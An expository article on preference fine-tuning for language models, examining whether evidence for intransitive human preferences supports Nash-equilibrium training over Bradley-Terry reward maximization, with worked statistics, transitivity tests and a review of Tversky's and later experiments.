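# Do intransitive human preferences justify game-theoretic preference fine-tuning?

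## The two training objectives and the argument that links them to intransitivity

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model that pushes the model towards responses people prefer. It comes after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, after further training on examples of good answers. Developers train on comparisons between responses because most people can say which of two responses they prefer, even though nobody can write down in full what makes a response good.

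Developers usually train a model on human comparisons by fitting a numerical score, the reward, to the comparisons and then training the model to produce high-scoring responses. A newer family of methods drops the score and treats training as a game between models, where the aim is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Proponents most often defend the game by pointing to intransitive preferences, which no score can reproduce because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

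### Comparisons and preference probabilities

An annotator sees a prompt $x$, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far, and picks one of two responses, $y$ and $y'$. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Some developers instead ask annotators to rank a handful of responses, but often break the ranking into pairs afterwards (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Either way, the record shows which response won but not by how much.

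The preference probability underlying these records, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ for the prompt $x$. Because the rater has to choose, $P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1 - P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, and a response compared with itself has a preference probability of one half. Since the probability pools raters, a value of 0.5 can come from raters who are all indifferent or from two equally large groups with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish these cases. Many developers now use an LLM judge as the rater, asking a language model which of two responses is better.

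### Reward maximization

The standard method assumes that the preference probabilities have a simple form, the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each response has one reward $r(x,y)$, and only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. For example, if three responses have rewards $0$, $\log 2$ and $\log 9$, the middle one beats the lowest with probability $2/3$, the highest beats the lowest with probability $9/10$, and the highest beats the middle one with probability $9/11$. Because the log-odds are reward differences, any two of these win rates determine the third.

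The reward is itself a neural network, with parameters $\theta$. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big).$$

A comparison adds about 0.13 to this sum if the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below the rejected one. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, minimizing the sum is the same as choosing the rewards under which the annotators' choices were most probable.

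Next comes the language model. Researchers call it a policy, $\pi$: a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over responses. Reward maximization looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. Developers include the penalty because the reward network is reliable only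 near the responses that annotators compared. Far from those responses, a policy can learn to produce text that the network scores highly but people rate poorly.

If the policy could take any form at all, the solution would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

A smaller weight $\tau$ makes the trained policy favor higher-reward responses more strongly. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by $\log 2$, the trained policy gives the higher-reward one twice as often as the other when $\tau = 1$, and 1,024 times as often when $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest fitted reward, and a small error in the fitted rewards can decide which response that is.

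Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that inverts this formula, using the ratio of the policy to the reference model as the reward, so developers don't train a separate reward network. DPO still makes the underlying assumption, because its loss comes from substituting that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains.

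### The preference game and the Nash policy

In the game-theoretic alternative, developers train a preference model that takes in two responses and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ directly, instead of a network that scores one response. This is ordinary supervised learning. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the observed choices. The win rates do not have to come from a single score for each response. Developers can also skip this training and ask an LLM judge to compare each pair.

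Preference probabilities between responses then give preference probabilities between policies. Draw a prompt, let each policy answer it, and ask how often raters prefer the first answer:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Now imagine two players. One chooses $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$; the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives the remainder, $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The Nash objective is to play this game as safely as possible, choosing the policy whose result against its worst opponent is best:

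$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is the Nash policy. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching to another policy.

The highest win rate a player can guarantee in this game is one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, if the first player can guarantee at most $v$, the second can guarantee $1 - v$. Both players have the same policies and rules, so their guarantees must be equal, and $v = 1 - v$ gives one half. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can copy it and a policy wins half the time against itself. A Nash policy therefore beats or ties every rival.

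The guarantee depends on mixed policies, which give several different responses to the same prompt with positive probability. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each two times in three. A policy that always gives $a$ wins only a third of the time against one that always gives $c$. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half the time against any policy. Against $c$, for example, its responses win $1/3$, $2/3$ and $1/2$ of the time, which averages to $1/2$. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, studied systems, such as search engines, that learn from which of two results a user prefers. They called a policy that wins at least half the time against any other a von Neumann winner, and proved that one always exists. They also observed that if one option beats every other (a Condorcet winner), then always choosing it is the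 only von Neumann winner. Voting theorists had studied the same solution since the 1960s as the maximal lottery.

In language-model training the game usually carries the same penalty as reward maximization, applied to both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This game still has a value of one half, and Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that its equilibrium is unique. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion models, which most image generators use.

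*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that training one model is enough to solve the game, because the game is symmetric. This avoids training two models against each other, which takes a lot of compute and tends to be unstable. The method samples several responses from the current model, has a judge compare them in pairs, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward for that training step. Like a Bradley-Terry reward, this gives each response a number, but the number is relative to the current policy and changes as the policy changes.

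### From cycles to the case for the game

That no scalar reward can represent a cycle takes two lines to prove. If majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, then a reward that reproduced those majorities would have to satisfy

$$r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a),$$

and no number is greater than itself. The Bradley-Terry fit does something milder than fail, which is why the problem is easy to miss in practice. Given the two-in-three cycle above, with every pair compared equally often, it assigns all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair. Strong and regular preferences look, in the fitted reward, like indifference.

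The case for the Nash objective builds on this. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Real preferences over model responses contain cycles.
2. A scalar reward fitted to those preferences loses the cycles.
3. The loss changes the policy that training reaches.
4. The Nash policy is the better policy.

Munos and colleagues introduced the argument to the language-model literature in a paper first circulated in 2023, and Swamy and colleagues made it a little later. Neither group numbers its premises, and both offer other reasons, but all four claims appear in their papers.

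The premises are of quite different kinds. That a reward loses cycles is a theorem, and only the size of the loss is open. Whether the loss changes the trained policy depends on where the cycles sit. If one response beats all the others, the unpenalized Nash policy gives that response every time, however tangled the preferences among the also-rans. And if a reward explains all the preferences, Swamy and colleagues note, the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy coincide. (That too is a statement about unrestricted policies. Munos and colleagues construct a case in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true and the objectives still disagree, because the policy may not take every form. A disagreement between the objectives is therefore no proof of a cycle.)

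The last premise is a judgement about what fine-tuning is for. Its defenders appeal to fairness between raters. Swamy and colleagues argue that randomizing over a cycle avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, and Munos and colleagues argue that it reflects the diversity of preferences better than a single answer does. Someone could accept the first three premises and still doubt that picking an answer at random is the right way to handle a three-way cycle.

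Some of the other reasons for the game would hold even if preferences were never cyclic, so they deserve separate consideration. Swamy and colleagues give an example with two responses and two camps of equal size. No cycle is possible, yet a tiny error in the fitted reward may lead a reward maximizer to serve only one camp. Munos and colleagues add that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fitted rewards depend on which responses happened to be in the training data, whereas a pairwise probability does not depend on what else the annotators compared.

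### How the literature supports the first premise

Of the four claims, the one that real preferences contain cycles is the one that needs data, and the founding papers offer little. Munos and colleagues call the question of whether people have intransitive preferences "a subject of longstanding research" and cite work on each side from psychology and physics. They add that pooled preferences may be intransitive even if every individual's are transitive. Swamy and colleagues make a stronger claim, that transitivity contradicts what psychology has found about human decisions. They cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 article on intransitive preferences and a 1970 *Scientific American* column by Martin Gardner. For groups of raters, they cite a 1954 article by Kenneth May.

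Gardner's column "The paradox of the nontransitive dice" describes three dice that each beat the next, in a cycle, more often than not. Munos and colleagues rebuild the paradox with three policies that each give one of three numbers with equal probability, and the higher number wins. The first policy gives 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. But the preferences over the numbers themselves are transitive, so a scalar reward ranks all nine correctly, and a model that is free to answer 9 every time beats all three policies. Dudík and colleagues appropriately cite the column when discussing transitivity among policies, but it provides no evidence about human judgement.

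Later papers have mostly stated the claim more strongly without adding evidence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) says that real human judgements often violate transitivity, citing Gardner, Tversky and a 2015 article on intransitivity. Raheja and Pochhi write that "Human preferences exhibit cycles", citing there only Munos and colleagues, who had left the matter open. *S-SPPO* (2026) treats intransitivity as inherent in human preferences and cites an earlier paper on self-play training. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) is more cautious, referring to "possibly nontransitive" preferences, and Halpern and colleagues say only that pooling the preferences of consistent annotators may produce a cycle. The premise may still be true, but the number of papers that assert it is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

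*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Swamy co-wrote, applies the argument to LLM judges. If a judge's verdicts are cyclic, every response loses to some other response, so there is no best policy for a reward to represent, and training should look for a policy that does well against its worst opponent. The authors test the judges' verdicts for cycles themselves instead of relying only on citations. Their evidence concerns fine-tuning with machine feedback, though, and a cycle in a language model's verdicts may be a defect that no human rater shares.

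## What counts as an intransitive preference

Calling a set of preferences intransitive can mean several things, most of which don't require a cycle. Raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so transitivity is defined on win rates, and statisticians distinguish several strengths of it. The case for the Nash objective needs the weakest form to fail, because only then do majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is already wrong when one of the stronger forms fails, even if the responses still have a clear order from best to worst.

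### Grades of transitivity

Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that response A is preferred to response B on a fixed prompt, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 1/2. The grades of transitivity differ in how high $p_{AC}$ must then be. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give the usual order of these grades, and the Bradley-Terry model is at the strict end.

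| Grade | Condition | If $p_{AB}=0.6$ and $p_{BC}=0.8$, then $p_{AC}$ must be |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $p_{AC}$ is at least one half | 0.5 or more |
| Moderate | $p_{AC}$ is at least the smaller of the other two | 0.6 or more |
| Strong | $p_{AC}$ is at least the larger of the other two | 0.8 or more |
| Linear | Each response has a score, and one increasing function turns every score difference into a win rate | more than 0.8 |
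| Bradley-Terry | Linear, and the function is the logistic curve $\sigma$ | exactly 6/7, about 0.857 |

Every condition in the table implies the ones above it. Weak transitivity is the least demanding condition that still guarantees a ranking, possibly with ties, in which no response loses by majority to one ranked below it. If no pair is exactly tied, weak transitivity fails only where there is a Condorcet cycle. (With ties it can fail more quietly: A ties with B, B beats C, and C beats A.)

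People who build rankings often assume one of the strict grades of transitivity. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) model votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They take stochastic transitivity as an axiom and focus on the linear kind. That is reasonable for building a leaderboard, but a model that assumes transitivity cannot provide evidence on whether the votes are transitive.

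### How the Bradley-Terry model can fail without a cycle

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. A beats both of the others and B beats C, so weak transitivity holds and A is the Condorcet winner. Strong transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the two 70% rates is even further off, since it predicts that A beats C about 84.5% of the time. Preferences like these could arise if each step from C to B to A makes the answer more accurate but slightly colder in tone, and raters overlook the difference in tone at each step but notice it between A and C.

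On the log-odds scale the failure has a size. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are reward differences, so they must cancel on a trip around the triangle:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

In the example the log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C, and 0.41 for A over C. The trip gives $0.85 + 0.85 - 0.41 = 1.29$. Spread evenly over the three pairs, the discrepancy is 0.43 each, and taking it out leaves log-odds that scores can reproduce. With the pairs in the order AB, BC, AC:

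$$(0.85,\ 0.85,\ 0.41) = (0.42,\ 0.42,\ 0.84) + (0.43,\ 0.43,\ -0.43).$$

The first vector on the right comes from scores of 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. The second is the cyclic component, which favours A over B, B over C and C over A, all by the same amount.

This is the smallest case of the Hodge decomposition, a result from geometry that *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied to rankings. Any complete table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. A response's score is its average log-odds against every response in the table, counting the comparison with itself as zero. For A this is $(0 + 0.85 + 0.41)/3 = 0.42$. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds gives the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the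 whole table. In the example, the cyclic part makes up 35% of that total.

A table of win rates for ten responses covers 45 pairs. Scores account for nine of its degrees of freedom and the cyclic part for the other 36, so estimated win rates will practically always have some cyclic component, if only from sampling error. Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the part that scores don't explain to certify how reliable the ranking is. They also distinguish local inconsistency, which shows up in triangles, from inconsistency that appears only on longer loops when some pairs were never compared. In their illustration, gourmets' combined preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. This local inconsistency leaves the ranking of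 the two groups intact.

Preferences can therefore have a cyclic component without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, derive the transitivity thresholds for three items with scores spaced $\alpha$ apart and a cyclic component of $\beta$ per pair. Strong transitivity holds only while $\beta$ is below about half of $\alpha$, and weak transitivity holds until $\beta$ reaches twice $\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.42 and $\beta$ is 0.43, so $\beta$ is about twice the limit for strong transitivity (0.21) and about half the limit for a cycle (0.84). With the same scores, a cycle would require raters to prefer A to B at least about 78% of the time and still prefer C to A.

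If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such preferences predicts win rates of about 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.70 for A over C. The order is right, but the fit makes A against C the most lopsided comparison when it is really the closest. These predictions nearly match the score part of the decomposition. Okahara and colleagues caution that the match is not guaranteed for win-or-lose votes, because the Bradley-Terry fit works on probabilities and the decomposition works on log-odds.

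The size of the cyclic component also depends on the choice of the log-odds scale. The model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one. Under that model, if response A beats B and B beats C with win rates of 0.7 each, then A beats C with a win rate of 0.853. One score per response accounts for all three win rates, yet the log-odds decomposition gives a cyclic component of −0.02 per pair. A component that small may only mean that the logistic curve is slightly wrong.

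### Games that are transitive but not additive

Competitive games offer far more repeated comparisons than annotation projects do, and their results often seem to be transitive without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study the Elo rating, which is essentially the Bradley-Terry model applied to players. They use "additive" to mean that the log-odds of winning add up along a chain of players, as Elo requires.

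Elo can misrank players even in a transitive game. Suppose player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. Player 1 is the Condorcet winner, but player 2 wins more games overall (an average of 67.5% against 55%). A Bradley-Terry model fit to a balanced round robin always orders players by total wins, so it ranks player 2 first and predicts that player 2 beats player 1 about 59% of the time. A scalar reward can therefore rank the wrong response first without any cycle in the preferences, because one response does very well against weak competition. The preferences in this example violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity.

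Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength $u$ and a positive consistency $v$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big).$$

A player with high consistency $v$ reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. Elo is the special case in which every $v$ equals one. The general form of the model also allows $v$ to be zero or negative, which lets it represent cyclic games. In tests that used four fifths of the win rates in a collection of game results from earlier research to predict the rest, the two-number model beat Elo on average. The largest gains were on games that experts consider cyclic, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields.

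For human players, Bertrand and colleagues used 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. On the chess data, the fitted model was fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, and strongly transitive when the cutoff was 60 or 70. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 meetings per pair. The chess result is decent evidence that strength in chess is close to one-dimensional, but it doesn't show how many cycles there are. They prove that a game with only these two numbers per player is either entirely transitive or entirely cyclic (leaving aside a borderline case), so their best fit cannot show a mostly transitive game with a few real cycles. Players who meet more than 80 times may also be unusual.

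### Cycles that appear by chance

The 80-meeting cutoff was there to reduce noise, which is a much bigger problem for preference data. Annotation datasets often have only one vote per pair, and votes can form a cycle even when the underlying win rates do not. If raters cannot tell three responses apart and flip a coin for each pair, the three votes have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive. Biologists use the same baseline for animals. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* measures which of two males a female fish spends more time near, and compares the share of transitive choices with the six in eight expected by chance.

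But a population with real preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly can produce nearly as many apparent cycles as coin flipping. With win rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, one vote per pair produces a cycle 22% of the time. The table gives the probability that three responses appear to form a cycle when the majority decides each pair.

| True preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | 1 vote per pair | 5 votes | 25 votes |
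|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry holds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Transitive, not additive | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% | 24% | 15% |
| Real cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% | 50% | 88% |

With one vote per pair, we can hardly distinguish a real cycle from three responses that nobody can tell apart. Even 25 votes per pair leave a 15% chance of a false cycle in the example from the previous section, where A beats C by only 60 to 40. How often cycles appear by chance also depends heavily on how close the responses are. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988, single votes form a cycle only 2% of the time. A 5% rate of cyclic triples could therefore be well above chance for one set of responses and far below it for another. This applies equally to human votes and an LLM judge's verdicts.

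The direction of the cycles provides information that their overall rate does not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, single votes are equally likely to form the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or its reverse. In general, the ratio of the two probabilities is $e$ raised to the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the loops have probabilities of 19.6% and 5.4%, a ratio of 3.6, which is $e^{1.29}$. To detect this imbalance, researchers need repeated votes on the same three responses. If they pool single votes from thousands of unrelated triples, the labels A, B and C are arbitrary and the directions cancel out.

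### What a test has to control for

Evidence of intransitivity therefore requires, at minimum, repeated votes on pairs that form a closed loop. A dataset with two responses per prompt can't show a cycle among responses. More generally, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that if the compared pairs form no closed loop, scores fit the data perfectly and the statistic in their family of tests is zero, whatever the true preferences are. The votes on a pair also need to be independent, which is doubtful if a rater remembers the last answer. A careful design takes a lot of data. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to the front of the brain, used 15 choices for each of the ten pairs among five items, in every category of item.

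The observed cycles then need to be compared with what a transitive population would produce, and counting cycles is a weak way to do this. The classic test, by Kendall and Smith in 1940, counts the triples that form cycles. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten graded comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cyclic patterns. Kendall and Smith's test detected the patterns in 7.8% of simulations, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Singh and Davidov's own test, which adds up the gaps between the observed margins and the margins that the best-fitting scores predict, detected them in 81.8%. Some of the gain comes from using margins, which yes-or-no votes do not record. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for the Bradley-Terry model but call a proper test for yes-or-no votes an open problem.

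Their null hypothesis is that the cyclic component is zero, so rejecting it shows that scores do not suffice, but not that a cycle exists. They applied the test to nine NBA seasons and rejected the null in every one, though only narrowly in 2023–24 (p = 0.045). In that season, 12 of the 30 teams took part in observed cycles. A team in an observed cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for a team that was not. Two teams meet only a few times a season, so many of these cycles may well be due to chance. It would be sensible for preference studies, too, to check whether a cycle recurs in fresh data.

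A third complication is that a rater may switch between rankings, each of which is perfectly consistent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* describes the mixture model for this case, in which a person, animal or language model draws one transitive ranking at random for each choice. The win rates must then satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2$$

for every three options, in both directions around the loop. The reason is that any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a loop. For up to five options, these inequalities are the only constraints that the mixture model adds.

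Choices can satisfy the mixture model and violate weak transitivity, or the reverse. A rater who uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each. These win rates form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive. Pooling raters who each keep to one ranking can create a Condorcet cycle in the same way. Win rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C are weakly transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because the rates around the loop add up to 2.2 (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) and a mixture allows at most 2. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed a brain-imaging study that had introduced its own numerical index of intransitivity. They objected that the index was not based on a model of choice, and reclassified the participants using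 both the mixture model and weak transitivity.

Tests of this sort usually assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against that assumption. When they find none, the preferences may be transitive, or there may be too little data to detect a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, and concludes that it holds only if the votes provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

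The method needs $n$ votes on every pair. For each triple, take the observed win rates around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A). The triple is cyclic if all three rates are above one half or all three are below it. To measure how far the data are from the first kind of cycle, take every rate $x$ that is below one half and add up the cost of moving it there,

$$2n\big[x \log 2x + (1-x)\log(2-2x)\big].$$

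The same calculation for the rates above one half gives the distance from the opposite cycle, and the smaller of the two totals is the triple's distance. The test statistic is the smallest of these distances over all triples. If it exceeds 4.23, the test rejects the null at the 5% level and the responses count as weakly transitive.

With win rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the rates around the loop are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. The nearest cycle requires raising only the 0.4, so with $n$ votes per pair the test statistic is about $0.04n$. Ruling out a cycle therefore takes a little over 100 votes on each of the three pairs, even if the observed rates exactly equal the true ones. The threshold of 4.23 is the same for three responses or a thousand, because the test rejects the hypothesis of a cycle only when every triple is far from one, and extra triples cannot make that easier.

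Toyoda's simulations used 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 votes per pair. In the hardest case for the test, it wrongly concluded that preferences were transitive close to 5% of the time. An older test of the same null hypothesis, which assumes that no pair is close to evenly matched, made this error well over 5% of the time in that case. The older test was generally better at recognizing transitive preferences when every true win rate was 0.55, so the new test gives up some power for its reliability. Okahara and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative for win-or-lose data. They fit the score part and the cyclic part together, with a prior that shrinks the cyclic part towards zero, and report a probability for each grade of transitivity instead of testing for just one.

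Neither method can distinguish a rater who contradicts himself from one who switches between consistent rankings, because both use only the win rates, and they test for grades of transitivity rather than for the mixture inequalities. Toyoda's test also requires the same number of votes on every pair. Preference datasets for language models usually have few or no votes on some pairs, a case Toyoda leaves to future work.

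## Whether individual people have intransitive preferences

Advocates of the Nash objective cite Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Its experiments tested whether, and under what conditions, an experimenter can reliably produce intransitive choices, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. Tversky lists seven earlier experiments that looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity and found no significant ones.

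### Tversky's gambles

Tversky started from a rule that sounds sensible but produces cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise, so he hires the higher-scoring candidate only if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. If three candidates have IQ scores of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively, he prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because their scores differ by six points. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

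To get people to follow it, Tversky built five gambles that each pay a fixed sum or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected people to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

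Tversky held a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices leaned toward intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, with filler gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's test rejected it at the 5% level for five. Participant 1, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

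Screening participants was legitimate for Tversky's question, but it means that five out of eight can't be used to estimate how common such people are. The cycles also depended on how he spaced the gambles. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern on these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he made the steps in payoff smaller.

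### Switching between consistent rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), raised a statistical objection and a conceptual one. Tversky had compared his test statistic with a chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues nevertheless counted 110 later studies that credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice. The machine-learning papers repeat this long-standing claim.

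Their conceptual objection is that a person who switches between consistent rankings can also produce cyclic majority choices, so they tested the mixture inequalities instead of weak stochastic transitivity. They examined 107 data sets from earlier studies, each pooling the choices of many participants. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly, while about five significant violations would be expected by chance at the 5% level. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequalities, one clearly (p = 0.01) and another borderline (p = 0.05).

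The paper also reports a rerun of Tversky's experiment on 18 University of Illinois students, who were not screened. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. The pairs came from three sets: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for gift certificates. One student violated the inequalities significantly on both sets of money gambles, and no student did on the gift certificates.

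These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the mixture inequalities are lenient. Participant 1's five win rates around the loop add up to 4.10. A single ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences, so the limit is 4, and with 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But a mixture can only come that close to 4 if it consists almost entirely of the ranking abcde and its rotations. One of these, cdeab, puts the $4.50 gamble first and ranks the $5.00 gamble above the $4.75 one but both below the $4.00 one. It is hard to think of a mood that would produce this order, whereas Tversky's rule explains the same choices simply. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test catches 77% of violations on average across 1,000 arbitrary tables of win rates, but the test's power against a cycle like participant 1's may be much lower.

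A scalar reward cannot reproduce cyclic win rates, even if they come from a rater switching between consistent rankings, so the dispute about raters' underlying preferences matters less for reward modelling. Tversky's own criterion is therefore the relevant one, and on the corrected test only one of eight hand-picked students clearly fails it.

### Separating errors from true cycles

Pooled data are weak evidence about whether individuals have intransitive preferences. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a hypothetical group in which a third of the people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third rank X above Y above Z. The group prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z two-thirds of the time each. These win rates satisfy the mixture inequalities and every grade of transitivity except the linear one,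 even though two-thirds of the group's members are intransitive.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, relies on asking each person the same questions twice. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within the session and that each question has its own error rate. A cycle caused by an error will then rarely appear twice, because the person would have to make the same error again. The model uses how often each pattern of answers repeats to estimate the error rates and the share of people whose true preferences follow each pattern, including the two cycles.

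Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, in which 100 participants chose twice between each pair of gambles in 11 sets of three. In one set, gamble X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna predicted that people would pick the gamble more likely to pay more in each pair, and so choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

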